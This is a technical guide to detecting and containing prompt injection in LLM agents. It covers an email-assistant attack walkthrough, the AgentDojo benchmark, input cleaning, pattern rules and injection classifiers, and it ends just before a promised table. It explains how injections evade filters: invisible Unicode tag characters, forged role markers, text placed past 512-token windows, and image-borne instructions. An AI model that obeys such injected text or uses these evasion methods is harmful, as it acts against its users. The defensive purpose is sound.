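# Detecting and containing prompt injection at the API level

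## What prompt injection is and where an application can stop it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction, although neither the software's operator nor its user authorized it. In direct injection, the user types the text, working against the operator's instructions. In indirect injection, the text is inside something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and whoever wrote it may have no account on the system.

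A language model only turns text into more text, so the damage comes through the application, the ordinary program that assembles the model's input, sends it to the model through a programming interface (API) and acts on the reply. Many applications give the model tools, which are functions the application runs when the model's output calls them. Developers call such a system an agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful words from a chatbot as a failure of content and a harmful act by an agent as a failure of authorization. Much of what an application can do about injection follows from treating harmful acts as failures of authorization.

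### From request to action

Consider an office assistant that can read its user's mail, search the user's files and send mail in the user's name. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One of them comes from a stranger, and a paragraph in it addresses the assistant and asks it to find a confidential file and forward it to an outside address. The request then runs like this:

1. The application begins the model's input with the operator's instructions, known as the system prompt, and with descriptions of the three tools.
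2. It appends the user's message and calls the API.
3. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the tool that reads mail.
4. The application runs the call, appends the text of the messages (the stranger's included) to everything it sent before, and calls the API again.
5. The model replies with text for the user or with another tool call. If it follows the stranger's paragraph, it asks for a file search, and one round later it asks to send a mail with the file attached.
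6. The application sends the mail, with the user's own permissions.

The application, not the model, performed every action on the mailbox and the file store, and it could have refused each one.

Documents from a search enter the input by the same route. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual way to give a model fresh knowledge, the application searches a collection with the user's question and pastes the passages it finds next to the question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes in his collected posts, *Prompt injection*, how this went wrong without an attacker. Someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. The search ranked passages by similarity, so it always returned something, even when nothing matched well. It returned release notes containing a sample command that told a model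 to play a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model runs, software cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an integer. Willison points out that the difference between the developer's instructions and everyone else's text is lost in this single list. The model then looks up a vector for each integer. A conventional model has one vector per token, so "forward" starts out with the same representation in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer from context whether to act on it. Chat APIs attach a role to each message, but the role markers are also tokens in the same sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge a passage's source largely by how it sounds, even when the role marker indicates a different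 source.

One way to test how well a model separates instructions from data is to place an instruction unrelated to the task once in the instruction part of the input and once in the data part. A model that separates them executes the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments of this kind in which no tested model separated the two reliably, and neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem.

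Their own remedy, ASIDE, changes the model by rotating the vector of every data token by a fixed angle, so the same word is represented differently as an instruction and as data. Averaged over several open models, this cut the share of successful attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training against attacks. A developer who uses a model through an API cannot make this change. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues from stated assumptions that no mechanism inside a pipeline shared by instructions and data can guarantee their separation. The proof does not cover controls outside the model, and it does not rule out a low failure rate.

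### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published demonstrations against GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. His prompt asked the model to translate a passage that contained a contrary instruction, and the model followed that instruction even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain one. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" because developers were building these prompts by joining strings together, which is also how SQL injection arises.

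SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor typed into the query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who types a quotation mark and then more SQL ends the name early, and the database executes the rest as a command. A parameterized query closes the hole:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = ?", [name])
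```

The query's structure is now fixed before the name is added. The name fills the slot as a value, so no characters in it can turn it into a command. The developer doesn't need a list of known attacks or an estimate of how likely the next one is to work.

Willison hoped for the same thing from model APIs, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. The parameters were separate only in the API. By April 2023 Willison had come to think that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the obstacle is that natural language lacks the formal rules that let a SQL parser tell code from data, and that models learn to follow instructions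 wherever they appear.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against relying on the comparison at all. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, had met many web-security specialists who assumed the two flaws were alike. He gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A database engine is built to treat instructions and data differently. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and detection, special training and marking data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterized queries fixed SQL injection.

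He suggests comparing prompt injection instead to the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. The mail assistant fits this description because it can open the user's files and the stranger cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible aim is to make confusion rarer and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

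Narisetty and colleagues, by contrast, group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. They argue from the history of these attacks that structural separation worked where recognizing malicious input had failed. Since nobody can enforce that separation inside the model, they want to enforce it around the model. David C disagrees with them less than it seems, because he also puts safeguards that contain no language model ahead of attempts to keep malicious text out. His objection to the grouping applies to developers who hear "injection" and look for an escaping function, which doesn't exist for prompt injection.

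### Indirect injection, and how jailbreaking differs

In the first demonstrations of prompt injection, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone other than the user. They argued that when an application retrieves text for its model, an attacker can target other people's systems remotely by planting instructions in text the application will retrieve. They demonstrated this on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser and responded to text on it that was invisible to the user.

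They sorted the routes by who delivers the text. An attacker can plant it in a public place, such as a website or a code repository, and wait for a search to find it. The attacker can also send it, as the stranger does to the mail assistant, or get the user to deliver it, for instance in a passage the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat.

The usual rule, as Narisetty and colleagues set it out, gives high trust to the system prompt and the user's own message, and treats everything else as untrusted: retrieved documents, tool results, file contents, email, the output of other agents, and anything the assistant stored in memory earlier. Pasted text complicates this rule because it arrives inside the user's message and so receives high trust even when it comes from an untrusted source. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls at least one untrusted source, knows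 which defence is in place and can revise the attack after each failure, but cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model past the safety rules its maker trained into it. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text with untrusted text. A jailbreak typically embarrasses the model's maker, whereas an injection makes an application act against its own user, and the harm depends on what the application can do. The US standards agency NIST, however, classifies jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, calls a misclassification. The two do overlap when an application states its safety rules in the system prompt, because a user who overrides those rules has carried out a direct injection.

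The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters when buying a defence. A filter trained on jailbreaks has learned from requests for dangerous knowledge. It may miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, which contains nothing dangerous and is an attack only because of who wrote it and where it ended up.

### Where the application can act

An application has four opportunities to interfere with the stranger's plan.

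Before the model reads the email, the application holds it in memory as an ordinary string. The application can remove characters that are invisible to human readers, enforce a length limit, or pass the text to a detector, which decides whether it contains an injected instruction. The application can also withhold the email from the model. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

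The application controls how the email is presented when the model reads it. It can mark the email as outside material and tell the model to summarize marked text but never follow instructions in it. This makes the attack harder, but the application still relies on the model to ignore those instructions.

Unlike an email, a tool call is structured data, with a tool name, a recipient and an attachment, so ordinary code can check it against a rule. An application might, for instance, refuse to send any file outside the company unless the user confirms. An attacker can influence what the model requests, but persuasive wording can't change the result of comparing an address with a list of permitted domains. To judge how much such a rule is worth, David C recommends imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. With the mail assistant's tools, an attacker could send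 every file the user can open to any address.

An application's last chance to stop an injection is when data leaves it. The obvious route is outgoing mail, but data can also leave through the answer on the user's screen. Willison warns that an injected instruction may make the model show a false error message and ask the user to take the data to an outside website. He advises making links clickable only when they lead to domains the operator trusts.

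Defenses applied to the text lower the chance that the model follows injected instructions, and defenses applied to tool calls and outbound channels limit the damage if it does. Since 2023, Willison has advised designing for the case where the model follows them, on the assumption that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger any action available to the model. Logging helps at every stage. David C notes that attackers usually need several tries, and a run of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

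### Measuring a defence

A detector's true positive rate is the share of injected texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one email in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million emails, it catches 95 of the 100 injections but also flags 9,999 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the application deletes everything the detector flags, the mail assistant's user loses thousands of legitimate messages.

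For a whole application the central figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 5%, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and more than a 99% chance in a hundred. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones seldom are. Repeating a failed message may gain nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance than the formula gives.

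An application that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also measure task completion, which is how often the agent finishes the user's task, both with and without an attack. A defence that halts the mail assistant at the first suspicious message stops the theft, but the user never gets the summary.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many studies of defences take these measurements on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces. Each workplace has a state (an inbox, a calendar, a set of bank transactions) and tools that read or change it. A user task is a request in plain language, such as counting and summarizing the appointments on a given day. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as mailing a security code to an outside address. The security tests pair every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

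| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test, the evaluator writes the injected text into a placeholder in the environment that a third party could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it, so the designers know which messages and files a working agent will open and can make sure it reads the injection. The agent then works on the user's request, choosing its own tool calls. Afterwards, ordinary code compares the environment with its earlier state to check, for example, whether an email went to the attacker's address or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided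 against using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The evaluation uses three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attack in which the agent solves the user's task and the attack leaves no side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met in full, so partial successes don't count. For example, one travel task requires the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, scored 0% on this task, but it often carried out one of the two actions. A score of 0% therefore doesn't rule out a leak of the user's data.

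The benchmark has since grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in the four environments. Results from 2024 and 2026 may therefore be based on different sets of tests.

AgentDojo's first version also allowed only one user request per session, so it didn't test injected instructions that take effect only when a later request calls for the right tools. The larger problem is that designers of defences mostly run the benchmark's fixed set of injections, as Narisetty and colleagues found. Debenedetti and colleagues meant researchers to keep adding attacks, including ones that target a particular defence, and proposed counting a pair as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds. A low score on the fixed set measures resistance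 only to attacks written before the defence existed.

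## Validating and cleaning input before a model reads it

An application can check the stranger's email with ordinary code before the model receives any of it. Such code gives the same result every time it runs on the same message. The application has to remove invisible characters before it searches for a phrase, because the search misses the phrase if one of them splits a word. It also has to normalize text before it escapes forged message markers, because normalization can turn a look-alike bracket into a real one. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes a pipeline whose first layer normalizes each request and attaches a record of its trust level before any detector runs.

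### Recording who sent it

The application first records where the raw message came from. For email, the receiving server can verify a cryptographic signature attached by the sending domain, which stops a stranger from posing as a colleague. A stranger can still write from their own address, however, and a colleague can forward the stranger's text. The record therefore has to cover each part of the message and mark quoted text and attachments as untrusted, whoever passed them on. It also has to be kept in a separate field from the message text, since anyone can type "sent by the administrator" into an email.

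Some legitimate mail fails the check because mailing lists often alter messages, which breaks their signatures. Lowering the trust level of a message with a broken signature harms the user less than deleting it.

### Fields with a fixed form

IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* separates validation, which checks that input has the right format, from sanitization, which removes unwanted parts of it. Validation is very strong where the format is narrow. Suppose a supplier confirms a delivery through a web form, and the office assistant reads the result. The form has an order number, a day and a choice of morning or afternoon:

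```python
def read_delivery_form(form, open_orders):
    if set(form) != {"order", "day", "slot"}:
        raise ValueError("unexpected fields")
    if form["order"] not in open_orders:
        raise ValueError("unknown order")
    if form["slot"] not in {"morning", "afternoon"}:
        raise ValueError("unknown slot")
    day = datetime.date.fromisoformat(form["day"])
    return {"order": form["order"],
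            "day": day.isoformat(),
            "slot": form["slot"]}
```

Whatever an attacker types, the model receives only an existing order number, a calendar date and one of two words. The attacker can give a false date, but these values can't contain a request to forward a file. Parameterized queries provide the same kind of protection.

This validation can still fail in two ways. An identifier is safe only if it is short or the application looks it up, as it does here, because a pattern that accepts sixty letters and hyphens leaves room for a sentence. Also, when Python rejects a bad date, its error message repeats the rejected string, so an application that passes error messages to the model would also pass on any injection in that string.

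If the supplier confirms by email instead, the application can still validate the body. WithSecure's *llm application security canvas v2.3* lists length, format, language and character set as things to check. The stranger's paragraph passes all four checks because it is a few lines of correct English, like most of the mail in the inbox. A rule strict enough to exclude it would also exclude messages the user wants summarized. Subject lines, display names and file names are free text too, although they look like metadata.

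If the task needs only the delivery date, the developer can avoid the problem by collecting it through a form, or by having an isolated model reduce the email to typed values. But a model that has to summarize the email must read the body.

A size limit at this stage blocks attacks that depend on very long input, but also legitimate threads with months of quoted replies. The application should measure size again after decoding, because compressed attachments and some text expand. For example, standard normalization turns one Arabic ligature into 18 characters.

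### Normalizing text and removing invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has several ways to write what looks like the same letter. A normalization form called NFKC replaces many variants with a common one, so full-width Latin letters become ordinary ones. This prevents attackers from slipping a phrase past a rule by writing it in one of those variants. NFKC doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin letter it resembles, which requires a separate table of look-alikes. It can also change the meaning of text, for example by turning 10² into 102.

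The rule engine in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also collapses runs of spaces and decodes URL encoding and Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Some models can read Base64, so they may still follow an encoded instruction. But a product key can look like Base64, and decoding it would turn it into meaningless characters. It is safer to check a decoded copy and leave the original string unchanged.

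Invisible characters are a more direct threat because a message can look harmless to the user while containing text that only the model receives. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration that used Unicode "tag" characters, which mirror the basic Latin alphabet but display nothing, to pass hidden instructions to Microsoft's Copilot.

Deleting all of these characters would damage legitimate text, because some of them have ordinary uses. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters and found that 130 had no visible effect. Others display a sign, such as the Arabic number sign, or change the direction of the text. Even invisible characters can affect how the text around them displays. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character to keep letters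 from joining, many family emoji are several emoji joined by a different zero-width character, and the flag of Scotland is written with tag characters. A workable rule is to keep each of these characters where its script or emoji sequence requires it and delete it elsewhere.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the normalized text, and logging whatever the cleaning removed. A few stray characters may come from a word processor, but several hundred tag characters in a row are good evidence of an attack, and an application loses that evidence if it deletes them without logging them.

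### Reducing pages and documents to what a reader sees

Prompt injections on web pages are often invisible to readers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, added results from two search services for internet hosts, and confirmed 15,387 injections by review. Of these, 87% were invisible to people reading the pages. Most were in places browsers don't display, such as response headers, comments and metadata.

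The remaining injections, which were in ordinary page elements, are harder to clean. Of these, 2,397 had too little contrast with the background, 1,860 lay underneath another element and 1,358 were in tiny type, and many combined several of these methods. Only 281 used the standard style properties for hiding an element. A cleaner that checks only for those properties would miss most of the hidden text, so the application needs to render the page as a browser does and keep only what is visible.

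Many applications strip the HTML tags from a page and keep all the text, which makes injections more likely to succeed than leaving the HTML intact. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages with 100 different injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the tags were stripped, against 1.1% when they received the HTML. Stripping the tags keeps a hidden injection in the text but removes the markup that shows it was hidden. However, a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. With snapshots taken from the rendered page, the models also followed the injection in 1.1% of runs, and only 3.5% of runs failed.

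Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured what cleaning achieves on 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with injections in five hiding places. The figures are the share of questions on which the model followed the injected instruction:

| Hiding place | No cleaning | HTML sanitizing | Unicode normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
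| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

Sanitizing and normalization each work on the hiding places they were built for and do almost nothing elsewhere, so an application needs both. Sanitizing added 31 milliseconds to a typical request of about one second, and normalization added 5. With both in place, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

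Some of that loss is unavoidable. Image descriptions and screen-reader labels exist for people who can't see the page, and collapsible sections are hidden until someone clicks them. In office documents, the comments and tracked changes may be exactly what the user asked about. Cleaning also doesn't remove instructions written in plain view. Even with a further defence that made the model cite its sources, visible instructions accounted for 49% of the remaining failures.

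HTML can also represent an invisible character as a numeric code, which becomes that character only when software parses the page. The application therefore has to repeat the Unicode cleaning on the extracted text.

### Escaping forged message markers

If a stranger's email contains the same strings as the model's role markers, part of it can look like a new message from the operator. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, often gives each marker a single reserved number and may give the forged marker the same number.

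*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which the tokenizer encodes forged markers as ordinary pieces of words, leaving every character of the text unchanged. On three of four families of open models, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 98% to 40% on attacks that tried to trigger a harmful tool. On the small Qwen3 model, it fell by at most 8 points, because the wording alone was enough for that model to treat the forged message as real.

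This defence has two gaps. The usual tokenizer option covers only markers that the model's configuration declares as special, and in 33 of 67 configurations it missed the markers that enclose tool results. Attackers who searched for substitute spellings came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the success rate they had against an undefended model.

Only someone who runs the model can change its tokenizer. A developer who uses a hosted API depends on the provider for that step, but can put untrusted text in the API's field for tool results and escape known markers in it. Some developers instead rely on their template software's built-in escaping, which was designed for web pages. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested the default escaping of Handlebars, a common template language. The escaping rewrites angle brackets, so it broke every marker made from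 them, but it left Markdown headings and labels such as "Human:" intact. With GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of attacks using Llama 3's markers from 56% to 12%, while attacks using the labels succeeded every time, escaped or not.

Web escaping also turns "R&D" into "R&amp;amp;D" and garbles program code. Replacing only the exact marker strings does less harm, and mostly affects documents about chat models. Escaping can't remove headings and labels without ruining ordinary documents. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's source largely from its style, so an attacker can convincingly imitate another source without using any markers.

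### Keyword and pattern rules

Once the text is clean, the application can search it for phrases common in known attacks. Developers usually write the search rules as regular expressions, patterns that allow for variants such as "instructions" or "commands". The output is the same text with a list of the rules that matched.

Four studies measured how many attacks pattern-matching rules catch. Corll ran 75 patterns on public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted nine kinds of instruction in contracts and searched the contracts with five patterns. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, used a language model to generate questions paired with retrieved passages. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a largely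 pattern-based engine on 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections.

| Study | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Corll | 14.1% | Rate not given; 99.2% of alarms were real |
| Heimann and colleagues | 22.2% | 0.29% of 683 private contracts, none of 510 public ones |
| Rai | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | 73% | 10% |

The two higher recall figures come with false positive rates that would be too high for a mailbox. They also make the rules look somewhat better than they are. Rai's generated attacks included stock phrases that rules look for, and the 10% in *Beyond Pattern Matching* is two documents out of 20. The engine in that paper caught all six attempts at data theft but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. The five contract patterns caught two of the nine kinds of instruction. Even so, none of the eleven trained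 detectors that Heimann and colleagues tried beat those patterns on both measures.

The same words can be harmless in one place and an attack in another, and adding more rules won't fix this. Rai's example is "Delete all previous output", which is ordinary in a disk utility manual and suspicious in a news article. A keyword filter was tested on 120 pairs of passages, each pairing a harmless passage with a malicious one that shared a sentence, and it judged both correctly in 17.5% of pairs.

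Adding keyword rules to a better detector can make it catch fewer attacks. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, added keyword flags to a classifier based on word frequencies. On a test where the harmless texts used attack-like wording, the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 54% to 5%.

Rules are fast. Corll's rules took less than a millisecond, and Khodayari and colleagues chose keywords for their survey because trained detectors would have needed too much computation at that scale. Their 3,963 phrases matched 27,860 times in the main web archive, and 43% of the matches were real injections. Most of the others were in places like tutorials and news about prompt injection. Fewer than one page in 100,000 across the whole archive raised a false alarm.

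Rules also suit attacks that repeat. In the survey, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, although the survey searched by phrase and so was bound to find repetitive ones. When an operator discovers the same malicious message going to many customers, they can deploy a rule for its wording within minutes and run it on last week's mail too. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) likens filters to web application firewalls, which it considers at best a safety net for known attacks.

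Since a match is weak evidence, logging it is usually better than deleting the message. Akinrele and Gowda's scoring system stores the name of every rule that fired, so an operator can see why a message looked suspicious.

### Checking exactly what the model will receive

All of this fails if the model receives something the checker did not. The safe procedure is to finish assembling the text, check it, and send it unchanged. Checking extra versions, such as a decoded copy, is useful as long as the final version is also checked.

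Applications most often break this rule by sending the detector more text than it can process. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), many widely used detectors process only the first 512 tokens, less than a page of English, unless the application splits the text. If it doesn't, an attacker can avoid detection by putting an undisguised instruction on the second page.

Hosted services also have limits, though higher ones. Google Cloud documents a limit of 65,536 tokens for injection screening in Model Armor, which skips files over 4 MB. The *Model Armor release notes* describe a separate status, SKIP_DETECTION, for text that exceeds the token limit and in which the filter found nothing. An application that looks only for a positive match will treat that text as clean. It should treat the text as unchecked and either split it or keep it from the model.

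The version of a page that a detector reads matters as much as the page's length. If the detector reads the visible text but the model receives the HTML, the detector may miss attacks that reach the model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) therefore tests detectors on three text views of the same pages, and also counts how many attacks a detector flags in at least one view.

Attachments need the same treatment as the message body. If the assistant opens a PDF, the checker needs the text that the assistant's PDF reader extracts, because another reader may extract something different. Models that accept images can read the words in them, so a screenshot of the stranger's paragraph can get past every text check described here. The application can run text recognition on the image first, at the size the model will receive, but the software may miss faint or distorted words that the model can read. When the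 user's task doesn't need the image, leaving it out is more reliable.

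## Classifiers that score text for injected instructions

A pattern rule matches only the wording it was written for, but a trained classifier learns from thousands of examples and can also flag unanticipated wording that resembles them. The classifier gives each piece of text a score, and the application's code determines how to use it. Most of these classifiers are small enough to check every email before it reaches the office assistant's model.

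### From training examples to a score

To train a classifier, a developer starts with texts labelled 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a corpus of 76,204 texts from 49 public sources, checked for duplicates of test-set texts. Semalith sorts text into 22 categories, but a two-category classifier learns in much the same way.

The classifier is usually a small transformer, often Microsoft's DeBERTa, which already has general training on language. It doesn't write text. It turns the tokens into vectors, adjusts each vector in light of the others, and passes a single vector for the whole text to a final layer. That layer computes a weighted sum *z*, which a standard formula turns into a score between 0 and 1:

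*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

During training, each attack with score *p* adds −log *p* to the total error, and each harmless text with score *p* adds −log(1 − *p*). A harmless text with a score of 0.6 adds 0.9, and one with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The training program changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the total. Addagada trained for six passes through the corpus.

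The classifier receives only the text. "Forward the contract to Anna" gets the same score whether the user typed it or a stranger hid it in an email, although only the stranger's version is an injection. The application therefore has to use its own record of each text's source to decide which texts to check.

### Thresholds and responses

The application flags a text when its score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a filter for harmful prompts, has a default threshold of 0.25, but one family of disguised prompts required 0.03.

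If the stranger's email gets a high score, the application can do one of four things:

- **Block.** The application stops the task. The attack fails, and the user gets no summary of any message.
- **Replace.** It puts a fixed notice in place of the email, and the assistant summarizes the rest of the inbox. The notice shouldn't quote the flagged text, since that would deliver the injection after all.
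- **Ask.** It shows the user who sent the message and lets the user decide. This works only if the question comes up rarely.
- **Log.** It lets the message through and records the score. This protects nobody at the time, but the operator learns how often the classifier would have interfered.

Logging is the sensible way to start, because a developer can't know the false positive rate on a real mailbox without measuring it there. An application can also use two thresholds and withhold only texts that score above the higher one.

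### How many flags are real

The earlier mailbox example assumed one injection in 10,000 emails. The same detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. If one document in 1,000 carries an injection, then out of a million documents it flags 950 of the 1,000 injected ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 9% of the flagged documents actually contain an injection.

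Half the flags would be real only if the false positive rate fell below 0.1%. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tune their company's detector to a 1% false positive rate because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. In this example, even a 1% rate produces more than ten false alarms for every real one.

A high score is also weaker evidence of an attack than it looks, because attacks are far more common in training data than in a mailbox. Akinrele and Gowda used a training set in which 504 of 694 texts were attacks, which is odds of 2.65 to 1. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1, about 37 times the odds in the training set. If 1 in 1,000 texts in a mailbox is an attack, the same 37-fold increase gives a text with that score only a 3.6% chance of being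 an attack.

### Splitting long documents

For text beyond the usual limit of 512 tokens, which includes a marker at each end, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting it into segments and scanning them in parallel. The windows should overlap, or an injection that crosses a boundary may look harmless in both halves. In the following code, `classify` returns the score of one window:

```python
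def score_document(tokens, size=510, overlap=128):
    step = size - overlap
    starts = range(0, max(len(tokens) - overlap, 1), step)
    return max(classify(tokens[s:s + size]) for s in starts)
```

The function returns the highest score because an average would hide a short injection in a long document. If one window scores 0.99 and nineteen score 0.01, the average is only 0.06.

Taking the highest score has a cost, since every harmless window is another chance for a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1% per window and independent errors, the classifier flags a harmless document of 20 windows with probability

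1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Lowering the false positive rate to 1% per document would require a rate of about 0.05% per window. A threshold strict enough for that will miss more attacks.

A document's windows tend to share a style and subject, so their errors aren't independent. If the windows all failed together, the rate would stay at 1%, so the true figure lies between 1% and 18%. Developers should measure it on whole documents of the length their application handles. Published results often don't provide this figure. Goehausen and Sousa, for example, also take the highest score, but every text in their evaluation fitted into a single window.

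When a classifier scans windows in a batch, the delay grows more slowly than the number of windows. On a consumer graphics card, Semalith took 11.6 milliseconds for one window of 256 tokens and 42.1 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

### Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI's model and PIGuard

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters. These counts exclude the table of word vectors. The table adds another 192 million parameters to the larger model, according to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, which covers the previous version. The larger model also reads languages other than English.

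Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on public collections of harmless web text, user prompts and attacks, along with injections it generated and attacks from its own tests of the first version. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* also describes a modified tokenizer that resists tricks such as extra spaces inside words. The training error includes a penalty for excessive confidence on harmless texts, which keeps the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely. Meta credits this penalty with most of the improvement over the first version. On a private test of jailbreaks, the share caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% with the first version to 97.5% with the 86M model, and the 22M model caught 88.7%. On a data-centre graphics card, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to score a full window and the smaller takes 19.3.

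Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. Meta dropped the first version's separate label for text that might merely cause a model to follow unintended instructions, calling it "too broad to be useful". The narrower definition helps reduce false alarms, but it may exclude a stranger's polite request to forward a file.

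ProtectAI's model, now in its second version, is a fine-tuned DeBERTa with 184 million parameters. The LLM Guard toolkit uses it as its injection scanner. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that the model's card reports results on a private test set, so outsiders can't check them.

PIGuard, first released as InjecGuard, is the same size. Its developers wanted to correct a common fault in these classifiers, which learn to react to words such as "ignore" wherever they appear. They built NotInject, a test set of harmless texts containing such words, and changed the training to weaken the association between those words and injection.

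*Passing the Test You Trained On* compares these models on the text an agent's detector would see. Its author, a university researcher who offers no detector, ran the correct tool calls for every task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The first run contained no attacks, so the recorded outputs are harmless by construction. A second run with planted injections supplied the attacks. BIPIA, an older collection, plants injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

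The detection columns give the share of injections caught with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on that benchmark. The last two columns give the share of harmless outputs flagged at the default threshold of 0.5.

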